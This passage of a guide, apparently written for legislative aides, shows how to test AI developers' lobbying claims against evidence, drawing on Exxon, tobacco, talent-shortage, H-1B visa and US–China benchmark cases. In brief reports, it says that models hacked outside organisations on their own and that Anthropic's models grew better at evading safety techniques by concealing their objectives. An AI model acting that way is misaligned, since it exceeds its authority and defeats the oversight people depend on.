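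Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's warming projections proved accurate, depending on the scoring method. The lower figure comes from comparing predicted warming with the warming that occurred. The higher one adjusts for forecasts that assumed more or less carbon dioxide than people went on to emit. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government forecasts. Meanwhile, the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, said in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

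ExxonMobil has replied that its critics recast well-meant internal debates as a disinformation campaign. Company scientists published many of their findings in journals, which weakens any claim that the company hid the research but makes the contrast between those findings and its public statements easier to check.

An official who finds that a developer's internal forecast differs from its public one should first check that both describe the same quantity. New York's attorney general, for example, sued ExxonMobil for misleading investors, partly because the company gave one figure for the cost of future climate rules in public and used another in some internal planning. In 2019 the judge found that the state had not proved its case. The company had used the two figures for different purposes.

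For AI developers, the equivalent records would be internal forecasts of computing needs, results from unreleased models, and board papers on the cost of a proposed rule. Companies rarely share these voluntarily, and legislators may need a subpoena to get them. Other governments' files are an easier place to start, and a request for such files turned up OpenAI's 2022 paper.

### Warnings of danger

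Warnings that AI is dangerous can also be self-serving. In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI development should slow down. Both companies had reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations on their own. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) collected the reactions in Congress. Representative Troy Downing of Montana said that any of these executives could stop the work in his own company, so "there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of wanting to "leverage big government to suppress competition". President Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX". But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, described the recent incidents as "warning shots" and wanted Congress to act soon.

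The warnings combine a factual claim, that models broke into other organisations' systems, with a forecast of catastrophe. The factual claim is fairly credible on the companies' word alone, because admitting to such a break-in invites lawsuits and frightens customers, so a developer would rarely invent one. The organisations attacked can also confirm it.

The forecast is harder to check. Before Anthropic filed for its offering, it risked little by warning of catastrophe, and the warnings helped its brand. The State of AI, a news site, makes this point and argues that a prospectus is different because the company writes it under legal liability. That is only partly right, because liability also pushes companies to list dangers, including remote ones. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by others, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".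 That wording doesn't show how serious the company thinks the risks are. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company played the danger down for investors. If so, Anthropic was not exaggerating the danger in its filing, though it may have been more alarming elsewhere.

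In the more telling passage, Anthropic told investors that its models had already become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A company selling those models gains little by disclosing this.

Downing's argument is a conduct check, and it carries less weight than he gives it. Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This reply is convenient for Anthropic, but a sincere company in a race might also give it. If a sincere company would keep building 85% of the time and an insincere one 99% of the time (again, invented figures), then seeing Anthropic keep building should lower a 50% belief in its sincerity only to 46%.

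Anthropic's advocacy has also hurt its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its political positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, and that it expected to continue anyway. In February 2026, Nolan reports, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company declined to open its models to every legal use, ruling out mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Because the refusal put federal business at risk, it is evidence that Anthropic means what it says about those uses. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since even proof that the executives believe their forecast would not show that the forecast is right.

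Knott's charge is about who would gain from the rules, so policymakers can test it by reading the rules that the companies support. Anthropic told investors that the measures it advocates "would apply to us" and could slow its growth. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes these passages but argues that the company mainly wants to keep control of regulation. Her evidence is that it opposed California's SB 1047 and then endorsed the weaker SB 53. Her account of SB 1047 is too simple, because Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024 and, after legislators made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 fits Knott's theory badly, because its main duties fall on large frontier developers and not on small rivals.

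Critics have a stronger case with the federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company drafted it because policymakers had asked what ideas it had promoted for months would look like as a bill. He added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this explanation inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft stronger than the main Senate proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden. An aide checking whether Anthropic's warnings serve its interests should start with that preemption clause, because it is the part of the bill that would most plainly relieve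 the company of obligations.

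## Checking the evidence submitted with a claim

Filings and conduct help officials judge whether a company believes its own claim, but the company may still be wrong. Companies usually attach evidence for their claims, such as a study, a survey or a page of footnotes, and its quality varies widely. For decades, tobacco companies used commissioned research to fight smoking rules, and researchers who later reviewed it found that a few simple questions exposed most of its weaknesses.

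### A checklist for each source

1. Who paid for it? Look for a funding statement in the submission, then in the cited document. If there is none, search for the author's name together with the company's name and those of its trade associations. If that fails too, write "unknown" and ask the company.
2. Who chose the question? A sponsor can get a helpful answer honestly by asking what a rule would cost and never asking what it would prevent.
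3. Does the source support the sentence that cites it? Open the source, find the passage and read what comes before and after it.
4. Can outsiders see the data and the method? If nobody else could repeat the calculation, the result is only the author's word. (A later section covers data that a company won't disclose.)
5. Did the author measure the outcome or only expect it? Tax receipts from the year after a law are a measurement. A restaurant owner's forecast is an expectation, and so is a consultant's model of what a rule will cost.
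6. What is missing? Look for independent studies with the opposite result, for years or places that the author left out, and for the company's own research on the subject.

An aide can usually check funding, quotations and measurement without expert help. Judging a method often takes a specialist, whose time is best spent on the one or two sources the claim depends on.

### How much funding changes the answer

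The best estimates of sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them, come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

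Poor technique does not explain the gap, because the sponsored studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often, so a reader should look at the results before the summary. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other points at which a sponsor can influence a study, starting with how the question is framed. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, there calls the evidence of bias "definitive". That is stronger than the review's own grades for the evidence, which were moderate for the finding on results and low for the finding on conclusions. Part of the gap may also arise because companies pay for trials of products they have good reason to expect to work.

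A bias of this size is a reason to read sponsored studies carefully, but not to ignore them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an independent study favours a drug 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% of the time when it does not, and that a sponsored study does so 90% and 37% of the time. These figures roughly reproduce Cochrane's gap if half of all drugs work. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the drug works should become 80% confident after a favourable independent study and 71% confident after a favourable sponsored one. Ignoring the sponsored study would leave them at 50%. An unfavourable sponsored study should lower their confidence to 14%, compared with 20% for an unfavourable independent one.

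### Smoke-free restaurants

The gap between claims and evidence can be much wider outside medicine. In 1987 Beverly Hills rolled back a restaurant smoking ban, partly because opponents claimed the ban had cut revenue by 30%. The claim later proved unsubstantiated, but tobacco companies and their allies kept predicting similar losses from other smoke-free laws.

In 2003 a team of Australian and American tobacco-control researchers published a comparison of 97 studies on what such laws do to restaurants, bars and hotels. They had searched for every English-language study produced before the end of August 2002. To judge quality they used four criteria:

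- The author used objective data, such as tax receipts or employment statistics.
- The data covered the whole period since the law and several years before it.
- The author used statistical methods that separate the effect of the law from trends and chance.
- The author allowed for the state of the wider economy.

They could not trace the funding of six studies. The other 91 divided sharply:

| | Tobacco industry support (31 studies) | No industry support (60 studies) |
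|---|---|---|
| Concluded that the laws hurt business | 29 | 0 |
| Appeared in a peer-reviewed journal | 1 | 23 |
| Met all four quality criteria | 0 | 21 |

None of the 21 studies that met every criterion found harm, and four found a benefit. Of the 60 studies that used only subjective measures, such as owners' predictions or customers' stated plans, 59 met none of the criteria. Industry funding and weak methods were so closely correlated that the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the result.

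The researchers had a stake too, since they worked in tobacco control and a public health foundation paid for much of the work. To guard against bias, they had a third person, who knew neither the purpose of the comparison nor who had funded each study, sort the studies again. All three raters agreed on the conclusions of every study but one. Even so, an aide who quoted the paper's abstract would repeat an exaggeration. The abstract says that all the studies finding harm had tobacco industry support, but the text counts 35 studies finding harm, including the six whose funding nobody could trace.

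Weak studies of smoke-free laws still appear. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies*, a recent review of 37 studies on tourism, rated 13 as rigorous. The studies that reported losses often had weak methods. One relied on a survey of Californian hotel managers, without financial records to back up their answers.

### Plain cigarette packs

In 2012 the British government asked for comments on plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from cigarette packs but keeps the brand name and health warnings. The four largest tobacco companies in the UK sent 1,521 pages. In *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence submitted*, Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues listed the 143 research documents the companies cited and scored the 77 that the companies used to argue that the policy would not work. They based the scores on whether each document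 was about plain packaging, was independent of the industry and had passed peer review.

Only 17 of the 77 documents the companies cited were about plain packaging. Fourteen of these had links to the industry, and none had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The evidence review commissioned by the government drew on 37 studies, all on plain packaging and none with industry links, and 21 of them were peer-reviewed. The companies did cite respectable research, but mostly on other subjects, such as what leads young people to smoke. Of the 51 documents that had nothing to do with tobacco packaging, 47 were independent and 30 were peer-reviewed, so someone skimming the footnotes would have seen plenty of good journals. Only 12% of the 77 documents were both about tobacco packaging and either independent or peer-reviewed.

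The companies also argued that plain packs would hurt shops and feed the black market. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, obtained 74 items that the companies cited to support these claims. They found industry links in 35, of which the companies had disclosed three. British American Tobacco (BAT), for example, quoted a warning from the Tobacco Retailers Alliance, which it described as a coalition of independent shopkeepers. It did not mention that the Tobacco Manufacturers' Association funded the alliance, or that BAT and two other companies funded the association. To find the link to BAT, an aide would have had to check who funded the association as well as who funded the alliance.

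For two of the four companies, BAT and Japan Tobacco International (JTI), Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, compared quotations with the originals. They found 28 misleading uses of sources in 15 pages from BAT and 13 in 26 pages from JTI. Some examples:

- JTI reported that the government's review had found the "overall pattern of findings is mixed". The rest of the sentence said that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect on smoking.
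- BAT cited a survey in which none of the main reasons for quitting involved packaging. The survey had not offered packaging as an answer.
- BAT quoted an American estimate that the effect of graphic warnings on smoking rates was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". The phrase came from page 230 of a 231-page document. Its authors had estimated the effect in two ways, both of which pointed to less smoking, and blamed the uncertainty on small data sets.

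Experts hired by JTI reviewed 23 studies that supported plain packaging and rejected all of them. Their main complaint was that the studies did not show a change in actual smoking, which nobody could have shown before a country adopted plain packs. The complaint has some merit, because what people say about a pack is weaker evidence than what they buy. The smoke-free comparison gave studies lower ratings for a similar reason. But the companies themselves relied on self-reported attitudes when the results suited them. Officials can check, without using statistics, whether a critic applies the same standard to the studies on both sides.

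The four companies also left out their own research on packaging. Documents released through litigation show that tobacco companies had studied for years how packaging could attract particular groups, including young people.

Ulucanlar and colleagues needed 26 working days of an experienced researcher's time to check 105 pages, about four pages a day. At that rate, checking half of what the four companies sent would have taken more than eight months.

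When Britain adopted plain packaging, tobacco companies sued, complaining among other things that officials had given their evidence only "limited" weight. In his summary of *British American Tobacco & others v Department of Health* (2016), Mr Justice Green held that the officials were right because the evidence fell well below accepted research standards. The full judgment, *British American Tobacco (UK) Limited v Secretary of State for Health*, covers much of the checklist above: independence, peer review, the companies' internal documents, their use of existing research, and whether others could verify the work. Green wrote that some of the material "resembled diatribe rather than expert opinion". The companies appealed and lost, according to Green's later ruling on access to the court papers, *British American Tobacco (UK) Ltd v Secretary of State for Health*.

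The court also considered the papers by Hatchard and Ulucanlar, which the companies criticised. Anna Gilmore, a co-author of both, was an unpaid member of the council of Action on Smoking and Health, a campaign group that intervened in the case. Green said he had examined the evidence himself and reached his own conclusions. An American agency must consider the comments it receives, so reading weak evidence and recording why it deserves little weight would be safer than leaving it out.

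### What commenters cite on AI rules

Critics of AI lobbying often expect developers to copy the tobacco companies and overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic that scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested part of this idea by collecting 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal dockets on AI and using a language model to extract the citations.

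Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.40 times as many citations as those from businesses, those from civil society groups had 2.32 times as many, and those from trade associations had 1.67 times as many. Only individuals cited less than businesses, and businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so a developer's best-documented case may be in its trade association's comment.

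Citing one's own work was common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 56% did it at least once, and 38 of them (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55% of all the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this difference as a lead for further study. About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures do not fit Tran and colleagues' statement that businesses refer to their own research most often.

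These findings complicate the idea of information capture, since a regulator who opens a business comment is more likely to find unsupported statements than too many studies. They do not refute it, because the comparison holds length constant, and a company that writes ten times as much can still submit more material in total. The researchers also excluded every attachment after the first. This method would have missed JTI's 12 separate expert reports in the plain-packaging consultation, which made up 1,026 of the 1,142 pages JTI submitted. Only 165 AI submissions had more than one attachment, so including the rest would probably change the averages little, but a few very large submissions can overwhelm an agency. The researchers did not check who funded the cited sources or how accurately commenters used them, and companies also use channels other than public comments.

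When a business submits a comment without sources, an aide will usually need to email the company to ask for them. Sometimes the company will have none to cite because the facts are in its own records. If it offers neither sources nor records, the statement should count for no more than any other unsupported claim.

### Scoring an AI submission

The scoring method that Hatchard and colleagues used needs two changes for AI. First, it makes more sense to record who published a source and whether its data are open than whether it was peer reviewed. Peer review is a poor filter in this field because 42% of all citations to research in the 40 dockets were to preprints, and 44% of the distinct preprints cited later passed peer review. Second, the method should record whether the author measured an outcome or predicted it, a distinction that proved useful in the smoke-free comparison.

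The dispute over the proposed $103,265 visa fee offers a small trial. These are three pieces of evidence that CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce used against the fee:

| Evidence | Subject | Who produced it | Measured or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee would cost the Treasury money if filings fell by more than about a quarter | The proposed fee | CCIA's own research centre | Expected |
| Every 100 additional H-1B workers support 183 more American jobs | H-1B workers in general | An outside study; funding still to trace | Estimated from past data |
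| An earlier $100,000 payment cut filings from abroad by more than 90% | A different charge on different petitions | The Department of Homeland Security, which proposed the fee | Measured |

The only evidence directly about the fee comes from a group opposing it, much as most of the tobacco companies' evidence on plain packaging had industry links. This time there is an innocent reason, since nobody can measure the effect of a fee that the government has not yet charged. The scores are therefore a guide to what an aide should do next:

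- If a source is on the subject and is either independent or based on measurement, read it closely.
- If it is on the subject but is the sponsor's own forecast, find the assumption that drives the result.
- If it is good research on another subject, ask the company to explain why it applies. The Chamber would need to show that the jobs figure holds for the workers whom the fee would keep out.
- If it is off the subject and has no mark of quality, note it and move on.

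Two people should score separately and then compare. When the tobacco researchers did this, they agreed about 95% of the time.

Software now makes some of this checking faster than it was in 2014. A language model can list the citations in a long submission and set each quotation beside its source. Its output still needs spot checks, because the model that Tran and colleagues used missed about a fifth of the footnotes and references in a test set. If the submission comes from an AI developer, the aide should use a different company's model.

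## Testing a claim of a talent shortage

Nobody could have refuted Anthropic's 2023 claim of a shortage of STEM workers as worded, because "shortage" has at least four meanings, each of which requires different evidence and supports different remedies. A company may have good evidence of a shortage in one sense and ask for a remedy that fits another.

| Meaning | What would show it | What it supports |
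|---|---|---|
| Employers cannot fill posts at the going wage | Posts stay open for months and pay climbs | Higher pay first, then training or visas if supply responds slowly |
| A few people command very high pay | Rivals bid for named individuals | At most, easier entry for exceptional people |
| Hiring is slow | Long gaps between advert and start date | Faster recruitment or faster visa processing |
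| The country has fewer specialists than it would like | A target, and a count that falls below it | Nothing until someone justifies the target |

Only the first is a shortage in the economist's sense. An aide should ask the company which one it means.

### What a shortage does to pay and vacancies

Suppose employers want 1,000 engineers at $150,000 a year but only 800 people will work for that, leaving 200 posts empty. The employers who most need engineers offer more, which attracts people from other jobs and leads other employers to hire fewer. Perhaps at $170,000, employers want 900 engineers and 900 people want the work. A firm that still offers $150,000 can truthfully say that it cannot fill its posts, but the reason is the wage it offers.

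A real shortage should make pay rise faster than in comparable occupations, keep vacancies open longer, and keep unemployment low among people with the skill, although these signs can mislead. A shortage can last for years when training takes a long time, as it does for experienced researchers.

- Pay can lag. Myles Boylan, an economist at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much academic research, wrote in a 1985 draft that a large rise in starting pay forces most employers to adjust their whole salary structure, so they rarely do it for a brief shortage. Marr, in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, transcribed the draft from a congressional record.
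- Average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise. If firms stop hiring juniors, the people who remain are older and better paid. An aide should compare workers with the same experience.
- Vacancy counts are easy to inflate, because leaving an advert online costs an employer almost nothing.

### The Migration Advisory Committee's method

The Migration Advisory Committee, an independent body that advises the British government, has reviewed claims of talent shortages since 2008. Its method has changed, but it still works in much the same order.

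1. The committee selects the occupations that are skilled enough to qualify. In Migration Advisory Committee (2019), a presentation of the method, it classed 97 of 369 occupations as degree-level and tested only those.
2. It examines national statistics for each occupation, such as pay and vacancies. These have never settled a case mechanically, as the Migration Advisory Committee explained in a 2017 review of its indicators.
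3. It consults employers. One occupation can contain hundreds of job titles, and a shortage in one of them may not show in national data.
4. It asks whether migration is "a sensible response", in the words of the Migration Advisory Committee's *SOL methodology review*. An occupation can be in shortage and still fail here, for instance because employers could train people or pay more.

The Migration Advisory Committee's latest review, *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), applied a stricter version to jobs below degree level, such as welders, laboratory technicians and data analysts. Software engineers were out of scope because degree-level jobs already qualify for ordinary work visas. Occupations had to pass four tests in turn: a current or likely shortage, a credible plan to use more domestic workers, control of the risk of exploitation, and a judgement that visa access was appropriate.

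The committee began with 82 occupations. Government departments submitted plans for 46, and the committee recommended 28. Seven of the others failed the shortage test, and seven had plans the committee did not believe would work. It found no plan strong enough for the full three years of access, so all 28 received 18 months.

The statistics "rarely pointed conclusively to shortage", partly because the labour market had loosened. Britain had 0.4 vacancies per unemployed person in early 2026, down from a record 1.0 in 2022. The committee therefore relied mainly on the departments' written evidence, which it called generally weak, and gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. Data analysts and database administrators, the listed jobs most similar to those at AI developers, only narrowly met its statistical threshold. A lobbyist who cites a job's place on the list as proof of a shortage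 therefore overstates the committee's findings.

Some of the failed submissions made the error of forecasting a shortage by letting demand grow while holding the supply of workers flat. An American agency had made a similar mistake about demand forty years earlier.

### The missing 675,000 scientists

In the late 1980s the NSF projected that the United States would be short hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers. The first published projection, in April 1987, put the gap at 692,000 bachelor's degrees by 2010. The figure that became famous was 675,000 by 2006.

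Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, described how Peter House's policy division at the NSF arrived at its prediction. The college-age population had peaked and would shrink, and House assumed that the share of students taking science and engineering degrees would hold steady at 4% to 5%. He set future demand at the record number of science graduates in 1984–86, then added up each later year's projected shortfall from that record.

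This calculation did not measure how many scientists employers would want or what they would pay. The NSF used "shortfall" to mean the difference between an expected number and an adjusted one, but newspapers dropped that meaning. A table in the hearing record, which Marr transcribed, shows how the claim changed from one document to the next. A shortfall of people with science degrees became a shortfall of "professionals", then of 560,000 scientists and engineers by 2000, then of roughly 750,000. In 1990 a Maryland newspaper reported a "shortage" of 750,000.

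Congress cited the projection in a 1990 education law as a reason to spend more. House and a co-author wrote that the argument had "helped to justify" President Reagan's proposal to double the NSF's budget. The NSF's chief lobbyist denied that the agency had ever inflated its requests with bogus numbers but conceded that the figure "probably was useful".

The shortage never came, and many fields had a surplus of trained workers by April 1992, when a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing, according to West (1992), in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*. House told the subcommittee that he had described a hypothetical situation and never meant to forecast supply and demand. The NSF's director agreed that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

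Congress's audit office had also checked the NSF's claim that nine named people had reviewed the study. In *NSF Review*, Wells (1992) testified that eight of them said they had given no formal review and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials explained that by "review" they meant "professional interaction". An aide can make the same check with a few phone calls.

Eric Weinstein argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How & Why Government, Universities, & Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages* that the real purpose was to spare employers from paying market wages to American PhDs. He relies on an internal NSF study from 1986 that analysed wages, but the motive is his inference. The hearing record supports the narrower claim that NSF officials discussed pay in private while the public projection ignored it. Somebody also wrote on a 1988 memo from House that raising salaries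 was "not a useful policy option".

The technology industry had more success a decade later. In a presentation to the White House science office, Teitelbaum (2007) recalled that firms had lobbied with "dubious data" on unfilled computing jobs and that H-1B visas tripled from 2001, the year the industry's bust began.

### Leading AI researchers

Pay for the best-known AI researchers easily passes the test. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received anything like that. Both men had an interest in how the market looked, but an offer as large as Deitke's is stronger evidence than their statements because it commits Meta to spending the money.

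The offers show that a few people are worth a great deal to the companies, which is not quite the same as a shortage. If a developer spends $10 billion on computing power and one researcher can make it 5% more productive, that researcher is worth $500 million. Pay would probably be lower if the country had twice as many good researchers, but it would still be high. When Meta hires someone from OpenAI, the national supply doesn't change.

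A shortage of top researchers is also weak evidence of a shortage in the rest of the profession. Teitelbaum's *No Shortage of Shortages* (c. 2002) found "no credible quantitative evidence" of a general shortage of scientists and engineers, but noted very tight labor markets in new or fast-growing fields, such as bioinformatics. AI research is now a field of that kind.

### General software staff

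The 2025 evidence on ordinary software jobs points away from a shortage. The job site Indeed reported in July that American technology job postings were 36% below their early 2020 level. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published figures that year, based on a 2023 survey, showing unemployment of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among recent computer engineering graduates, compared with about 3% among recent art history graduates.

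Whether there is a shortage can depend heavily on workers' experience. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers kept growing. Pay changed much less than employment. The researchers attribute much of the decline to AI, but the end of the pandemic hiring boom and higher interest rates probably contributed. Whatever the cause, if young applicants cannot find work, there is no shortage of them.

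AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which makes a general shortage harder to believe but does not rule one out. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the code within Anthropic, but that the company might need as many engineers as before, or more, because each could accomplish more. A few months earlier he had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Those statements are compatible with a shortage of experienced engineers and a surplus of beginners, but hard to reconcile with a request for more visas at every level. A committee could ask any developer how many years of experience its unfilled posts require.

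On this evidence, top researchers are scarce, but there is no general shortage of software staff. Testing whether experienced engineers who are not famous are scarce requires pay data by experience, which the companies have and the public mostly does not. Coding tools have improved greatly since 2025, so an aide should look up the latest figures in each series before quoting these.

### Visa use after the 2025 fee

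A large fee on hiring foreign workers should show how much employers need them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Employers did not have to pay it for someone already in the country on another visa, such as a recent foreign graduate (Adams and Reese, 2026, *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*). The payment applied during the spring 2026 lottery season. A federal judge struck it down in June (Weaver, 2026, *Judge strikes down $100K H-1B visa fee*), and an appeals court order in July stopped the government from collecting it (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *US Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*). Trump still renewed it in September, until September 2027 (Sen, 2026, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*).

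Employers must register workers for a lottery, because the law caps most new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year. Registrations fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600, in the season when the $100,000 payment applied (Wolfsdorf, *H-1B Cap Reached*, 2026). That drop is poor evidence about the payment's effect, because the government also changed the lottery that season to favour higher-paid jobs, which discouraged entry-level registrations. Registrations had also fallen by 26.9% the year before, when there was no such payment (USCIS, *H-1B Electronic Registration Process*, 2026). Fewer duplicate entries explain little of that earlier fall, since average registrations per worker fell only from 1.06 to 1.01.

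Employers still filled the cap, with about two and a half registrations for each place. Such a queue shows that employers want more foreign workers, at the pay they are offering, than the law admits. Lobbyists often present it as proof of a shortage, but employers might be able to find workers in the United States by offering more.

The better evidence is the drop of more than 90% in filings for workers abroad, which the Chamber of Commerce cited. Most employers would not pay $100,000 to hire someone overseas when they could hire a foreign graduate already in the United States without paying that fee. This suggests the overseas hires were useful but replaceable. An aide should ask the immigration service for a list of the employers who did pay, with job titles and salaries, to see where the need was greatest.

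The $100,000 fee is negligible next to a top researcher's eight-figure offer, and such researchers can often use the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability instead. For an ordinary engineer, the fee may exceed half a year's pay. A developer that opposes the fee on the grounds that top researchers are scarce is therefore making a true but irrelevant claim.

Claims from the government and the press need the same treatment:

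- The 2025 proclamation stated that employers had "deliberately exploited" the programme to replace Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor", as HR Dive (2026) quotes it. The pay part is testable, by comparing H-1B workers with Americans of similar experience in the same occupation and area. Replacement needs layoff records as well, and wage data cannot prove intent.
- The Department of Homeland Security expects its proposed $103,265 fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, an estimate that assumes employers will still file 85,000 petitions (Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*). That means paying some $34,000 a year over a standard three-year visa. If the assumption is right, employers need these workers badly, which is what the fee's opponents say. If it is wrong, the revenue forecast is too high.
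- *Fortune*'s headline on Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, said that by the department's own estimate the fee would "paralyze 76% of small businesses". The department's figure was 11,051 small entities, or 76% of the small entities that filed capped petitions in fiscal 2025, and it expected a significant effect on them, according to WeGreened's *$103,265 H-1B Fee* (2026). Most small businesses never file one.

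### The case for skilled migration without a shortage

Teitelbaum and some economists have long doubted claims of a general shortage. Hal Salzman, Daniel Kuehn and Lindsay Lowell reported in 2013 that American colleges were producing two graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics for every one hired into those fields. They wrote for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by trade unions. Their figure is also weaker evidence against a shortage than it seems, because some graduates leave for better-paid work in other fields.

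Other economists argue that skilled migrants benefit a country whether or not it has a shortage. Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle estimated in 2010 that when immigrant graduates' share of the population rises by one percentage point, patents per person rise by 9% to 18%. According to Fragomen's *United Kingdom* (2025), the British Migration Advisory Committee's 2025 review of IT and engineering jobs found that immigrants working in those jobs had a positive effect on the public finances. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School found that multinational companies responded to tighter H-1B limits by hiring more people at their foreign offices. This lends some support to Brad Smith's warning that work would move abroad.

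The H-1B lottery offers a stricter test because chance decides which firms get workers, but the results conflict. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007 and found that the extra H-1B workers largely displaced other employees, had no significant effect on the firms' patents and raised profits. The effect on patents nationwide could still be positive if other firms benefited. Parag Mahajan and colleagues used the 2007 lottery and census records and found that winning firms grew and were more likely to survive, with no net loss of jobs for American-born graduates.

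These findings would hold even if there were no unfilled jobs. An engineer who founds a company or makes colleagues more productive adds to output even if 50 qualified Americans applied for the same job. A proven shortage also would not be enough to justify more visas, so the British committee asks separately whether migration is a sensible response.

The two arguments also lead to different rules. A shortage supports temporary visas for listed occupations, which should end when the shortage does. The argument from economic gains supports choosing people by ability or pay and letting them stay. It also raises the question of how the gains are divided among employers, migrants and the workers who compete with them, which the word "shortage" tends to obscure. If a developer switches to this argument when wage data seem to undercut the shortage claim, officials should not treat it as an evasion.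 It may well be the stronger case, but the developer should have to make it openly, with evidence about the workers the request would admit.

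## Testing a claim about a race with China

"Race", like "shortage", can mean several things. When a developer says that a bill would make the United States lose the race with China, the argument depends on four separate claims:

1. The capability gap, meaning the difference in measured ability between the best American and Chinese models, is what the speaker says it is.
2. China's government is pursuing the same goal as the speaker.
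3. The bill would change the gap.
4. Being ahead brings the benefit the speaker describes.

Most of the public argument is about the first claim because it comes with numbers, but a lobbyist can use almost any number to support the same request. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was close and that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If the lead had been wide, he could have said it was too valuable for regulators to put at risk. An aide should ask early on what size of gap would change the speaker's request. If no gap would, the aide can spend the time on the other three claims.

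### How CAISI measured the gap

The most careful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its list in advance, so it could not drop a test because a Chinese model did well on it. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was an unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Public questions tend to end up in training data, and a model that has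 seen them can score well without being able to do new tasks of the same kind.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 33 to 39 percentage points on the cyber test and the two non-public tests. On the other six tests, its lead was seven points or less, and the two models tied on one mathematics test.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that a model solves a task is

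p = σ(θ − δ)

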